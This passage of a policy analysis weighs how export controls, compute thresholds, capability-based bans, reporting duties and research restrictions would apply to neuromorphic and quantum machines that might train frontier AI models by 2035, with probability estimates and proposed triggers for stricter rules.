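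Until recently, the lack of a quantum algorithm for training language models was fair evidence that none was near. That evidence is weaker now that AI can also search for algorithms, so forecasters should be more cautious. But AI also proves limits on quantum speedups, as it did with the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem and the fourth-power gap in linear algebra. It may also find better classical algorithms, which developers could run on their GPUs immediately, whereas they couldn't run a quantum one until a large enough quantum computer was available.

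AI could shorten that wait. According to SIPRI, the draft Quantum Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2026 makes AI-based calibration, control and error correction of quantum computers a research priority.

### Forecasts to 2035

Supporters of alternative hardware rarely give dates. Hannas and colleagues think China's approach may win over a longer period but name no year, and Zhejiang University says only that Darwin Monkey "could accelerate" progress towards human-like AI. More cautious forecasters are more specific. Epoch AI expects that even China's conventional chip production will not catch up with NVIDIA by 2030. Even IBM's own quantum computing roadmap reaches a billion operations only in 2033 or later, and a run of 10^26 operations is 10^17 times as long.

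The evidence supports rough probabilities like these:

| Event | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains one of the world's most capable models mainly on neuromorphic chips | Below 1% | About 5% |
| A developer trains one mainly on quantum computers | Far below 1% | Below 1% |
| A major Chinese developer runs a tenth of its inference on chips like NorthPole or Loihi | About 10% | About 30% |

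The best reason to raise these numbers is that AI may speed up the work. Rhodium Group writes that AI systems able to build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close. Such systems could write the missing software and design the chips in months instead of years. They could not build factories or packaging lines that quickly, though, and they would also speed up conventional chip development.

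Someone could also discover a brain-inspired learning rule that needs far less computation than backpropagation. But developers would probably use it on GPUs first, because they already own millions of them.

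## Choices for future rules and their costs

If the estimates above are right, probably nobody will train a frontier model mainly on neuromorphic or quantum hardware by 2035. Governments therefore have to decide how much to spend on preparing for an unlikely event. They could keep the current rules, add thresholds for each kind of machine, write rules that apply to any hardware, require reports, or restrict research on the hardware.

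Two machines show how these options differ. One is a neuromorphic research machine like Intel's Hala Point, with about a billion neurons and up to 128 billion connections. The other is a future fault-tolerant quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, each running a million gates a second. Suppose a company uses the quantum computer to train a capable model, with an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

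| Option | Billion-neuron machine | Quantum computer that trains a model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Exports only | Exports; in the EU, possibly the model | Little warning of a breakthrough |
| Platform thresholds | Covered if the limit counts neurons | Covered, at a limit nobody can yet justify | Compliance work for small makers |
| Any hardware, by equivalent computation | Not covered | Depends on the counting method | Disputes over counting |
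| Any hardware, by capability | Covered only if its model is capable | Covered, but mostly after training | Testing, and vague definitions |
| Reports | Covered if the rule counts chips | Covered | Forms and some loss of secrecy |
| Research restrictions | A better successor is covered | The algorithm is covered, the qubits perhaps not | Lost research |

### Leaving the present rules alone

The US entry for neural computers probably covers exports of the neuromorphic machine, because its chips can learn. The quantum entry covers exports of the quantum machine at any error rate, because 10,000 logical qubits require far more than the entry's threshold of 2,000 physical qubits. Neither entry limits how an owner uses the machine within the United States, and a foreign customer could rent time on either one.

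These export rules would not require an American company to tell the government about a model it trained on the quantum computer. In the EU, the training might never reach the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but Article 51 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whatever hardware its developer used. But the Commission has to learn of the model first, and a developer that kept it for internal use would have little reason to announce it.

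Keeping the current rules adds no cost for laboratories or companies, but officials might first learn of a breakthrough from a press release.

### A threshold for each platform

Makers of neuromorphic machines advertise the number of neurons, but a regulatory limit based on that number would be a poor measure of a machine's usefulness for language models. A limit of a billion neurons would cover Hala Point and China's Darwin Monkey, although nobody has trained a competitive language model on either. It would miss IBM's NorthPole, which runs language models well but has no spiking neurons.

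Counting connections is not much better, because a network may use only a small part of a machine's nominal capacity. Kashif and colleagues' weight-change ratio would show that a machine is learning, but not whether it is learning anything important.

A limit on logical qubits in quantum computers would need to define "logical", which companies use loosely. Regulators could combine the number of logical qubits with the number of operations those qubits complete reliably, as IBM does in its roadmap. But nobody knows which numbers matter for AI, because the right limit depends on the algorithm. Fewer than 60 logical qubits might help with some of Zhao and colleagues' learning problems, while 10,000 would be far too slow for ordinary training arithmetic.

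Platform thresholds let an exporter check a number before shipping, without guessing what the buyer will do with the machine. This makes the thresholds more useful for export controls than for rules about training AI.

### Counting equivalent computation

The US control on model weights, since deleted, was based on the number of operations a training method required, regardless of the hardware used. Regulators could do the same for spiking chips by counting the operations a conventional chip would need for the same training.

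By that method, a network that filled all 128 billion of Hala Point's connections would use about 7.7 × 10^11 operations per training example. If the machine learned from 6,632 examples a second, the rate at which Loihi 2 read text in the language-model test, it would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after about 62 years. Learning is slower than reading, so it would actually take longer. A rule of this kind would not cover the research machine, which seems right given how little AI anyone could train on it.

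Quantum computers are much harder to fit into compute limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. Its definition of a training run covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", so it applies to any machine. Developers would count operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total.

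Neither way of counting operations suits quantum gates. If each gate counts as one operation, the 10,000-qubit machine performs 10^10 operations a second and needs about 32,000 years to reach the lower threshold. If regulators instead count the operations needed to simulate the gates on a conventional computer, the machine could reach that threshold in under a millisecond by running 620 gates on just 60 entangled qubits.

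Regulators could also ask how much computation a developer using conventional hardware would have needed to produce an equally capable model. This is the most sensible comparison, but regulators would have to test the model first, and they could then use the test results directly.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes a similar proposal. It would require reports on models that use more than 10^25 FLOP in total or run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, and would set hard limits at 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s. The limits do not name any kind of chip, and a standards body would decide how to count computation, including neuromorphic spikes and quantum gates. Enforcement, however, would rely on security features in AI chips and on the few companies that make them. Aguirre concedes that the amount of computation could become "largely irrelevant" and that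 governments would then need rules based on risk or capability.

### Defining systems by what they can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes the capability approach. In their summary, they define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity. The summary does not mention chips or training operations, and it refers to export controls only as a tool of foreign policy.

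The ban would therefore cover both machines if, and only if, someone used them to build such a system. This is a strength, because a developer could not escape the ban by changing hardware, and a laboratory simulating an insect's brain would fall outside the main definition. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would instead stop the construction of new data centres, but a company could still install a quantum computer in a building it already had.

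Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits based on capability, but they base theirs on training operations because nobody can confidently predict what an untrained model will be able to do. The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would deal with this uncertainty partly by banning systems with "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a new federal department would also require plans before development and give final approval before public deployment.

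The precursor traits make the bill much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill lists six traits, any one of which is enough for it to apply. The first is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, which the sponsors' press release attributes to models already in use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to the bill, but it bases this criticism on the sponsors' press release.

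Roll Call's examples of traits also include a system's ability to modify its own functions, which could cause trouble for neuromorphic chips in particular. A chip that learns while in use changes its own connections, so a loose reading might cover a Loihi chip learning to recognise handwritten digits. The bill's general test, that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, should exclude such a chip, but a university lawyer might not want to rely on that when violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

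Narrower traits would solve much of this without giving up hardware neutrality. In any case, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

### Requiring reports

Regulators can require reporting without first deciding which machines are dangerous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power checks that they have done so before giving them access. At first, the requirement would apply only to large training runs, to spare smaller organisations.

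The revoked American order on AI imposed a similar duty for large computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. At the reading speed used above, a machine like Hala Point would perform about 1.7 × 10^15 operations a second, which is short of the computing threshold by a factor of almost 60,000.

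The billion-neuron machine would probably be left off the MIRI treaty's register too. Countries would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, giving the location, type, number and connections of its chips. The machine's total processing performance (TPP) would be about 13,600, or 5% of the treaty's limit, and its 128 gigabytes of weights would be a tenth of the memory limit.

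The same definition has a different gap for quantum computers. The treaty counts only chips made with a 28-nanometre process or finer as AI chips, even though it allows for hardware repurposed for AI. Chips that hold superconducting qubits don't need such fine circuits, and trapped-ion computers store their qubits in atoms. The register might still include the conventional processors that correct a quantum computer's errors, if there were enough of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would probably need updating if a new way of building AI relied less on AI chips.

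A simple rule could close both gaps by counting chips or qubits instead of operations. For example, anyone who installs more than 100 neuromorphic chips as one system, or a quantum computer with more than 100 error-corrected logical qubits, could have to file a short report listing the owner, location, number of chips or qubits and main uses. Developers would also report any general-purpose model they trained mainly on such a machine, along with its scores on standard tests. These limits would be arbitrary, but a poorly chosen one would do little harm because exceeding it would only trigger a reporting requirement.

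Reports would not reveal a secret neuromorphic project. Darwin Monkey's 15 discs of chips would draw 1.5 kilowatts at 100 watts each, about as much as a hair dryer, so investigators could not find such a machine from its electricity use. They also could not rely on software that recognises AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a classifier that identified training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic. But the survey excludes neuromorphic, quantum and optical machines from its systematic analysis, so it offers no evidence that the method would work on them. A quantum computer with millions of physical qubits would be easier to find, because its builder would need large amounts of specialised equipment from a few suppliers.

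### Restricting hardware research

The MIRI treaty also restricts research into better AI chips, including faster or more energy-efficient designs. Scher and colleagues explain that efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide. They also allow for restrictions on other approaches to AI, such as "brain-inspired AI".

Under the treaty, the owner of the billion-neuron machine would not have to register it, but designing a more efficient successor could be restricted research. The treaty would also restrict a quantum algorithm that greatly reduced the computation needed for general-purpose AI. It would not clearly restrict work on better qubits, because its hardware provisions refer to AI chips.

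The argument for going this far is that limits on computation become ineffective if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below even the treaty's monitoring threshold.

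They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It would also be hard to enforce. They put the technical staff of leading AI companies at around 5,000, but the main chip-related companies employ about a million people. Work on a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers using ordinary computers.

The nearest precedent for secrecy rules is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional.

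Whether these losses are justified depends on whether one accepts the case for a worldwide halt to advanced AI. Without a halt, restricting neuromorphic or quantum research for the sake of AI safety makes little sense. It would stop work on low-power medical sensors and chemistry simulations while developers went on training frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs. The treaty exempts research on particular applications, but a chip designer usually can't know what customers will use a general-purpose chip for.

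### Acting early or waiting

Technologies are easier to regulate when they are new, but their effects are harder to predict then. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Today a government could contact nearly every maker of large neuromorphic machines in a week, and none has millions of customers who would object to a new rule.

Scher and colleagues add that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Safeguards inside chips also take years to build. Governments can insist on them because chipmaking is concentrated, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* forecasts that this concentration will weaken between about 2032 and 2036.

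These are good reasons to pay attention, but weaker reasons to write limits now. Governments can change rules much faster than companies can develop hardware. The American rule on remote access took effect the month it came out, while even Google's TPU took years to reach frontier training. A government that notices a breakthrough should have time to respond before anyone builds a frontier system on the new platform. A sudden improvement in algorithms would leave less time, but developers would probably use it on GPUs first.

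The long lead time for safeguards inside chips is a more serious problem. But engineers don't yet know what a meter on a spiking chip should count, and a law can't answer that question. The survey recommends that governments pay for research on immature mechanisms instead of passing laws that depend on them working.

The case for waiting starts with the same lack of knowledge. A limit on neurons or qubits would probably be based on the wrong measure, and companies would then design their products to stay under it. Licensing could also drive away the foreign researchers the American quantum industry relies on. Allies that doubted a control's purpose might refuse to copy it, leaving their companies free to take the business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. China's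 development of refrigerators for quantum computers may be a partial example.

Supporters of early action can answer some of these objections. Officials can learn which measurements are useful by collecting them, and requiring reports does not commit anyone to setting a limit. The general licence for foreign researchers and the matching quantum controls abroad suggest that governments can reduce talent loss and friction with allies. However, those allies already shared a fear about encryption, and there is no similar agreement that quantum computers threaten to change AI.

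The strongest argument for waiting is that neither neuromorphic nor quantum computing adds much to the present risk from AI. Supporters of early action can reply that governments should start monitoring the technology before a dangerous model appears. That supports a reporting rule, which would take a few dozen organisations some hours a year, but not a ban or a licence for every machine. Governments could let the rule lapse after five years unless they had found the reports useful.

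### Results that would justify a change

Stricter rules should depend on results that outsiders can check. These would be reasonable triggers:

| Observable result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Someone trains a network on neuromorphic chips with about 5 × 10^17 operations, as much as AlexNet in 2012 | Agree on how to count a spike |
| A language model trained mainly on non-GPU-like hardware matches a conventional one released in the previous two years | Apply training thresholds and chip controls to that hardware |
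| A major developer moves a tenth of its inference to chips like NorthPole | Reconsider how the chip rules treat on-chip memory, and whether remote-access limits should cover such chips |
| Researchers publish an algorithm that trains deep networks with at least a quartic quantum speed-up, including loading and readout | Estimate the machine it needs and consult allies |
| A computer with logical qubits solves a useful learning problem faster than the best classical method, and rivals fail to catch up within a year | Require notice before large quantum training runs |

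"Non-GPU-like" here excludes chips such as Google's TPU, which do the same matrix arithmetic as GPUs and already fit the existing measures.

The comparison with classical methods has to be demanding, because results like Origin Wukong's would have passed an easier test. Officials should therefore ask for a version of the experiment run without the unusual chip, and for the total time and energy used, including by the conventional computers that support the chip. For a neuromorphic model, they should also ask whether its starting weights came from a conventionally trained model, as SpikingBrain's did.

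A record number of neurons or physical qubits should not trigger regulatory requirements by itself, and neither should a new brain-inspired learning rule that cuts training costs on GPUs. Such a learning rule could matter a great deal, but regulators should respond to it by lowering the thresholds for conventional training.
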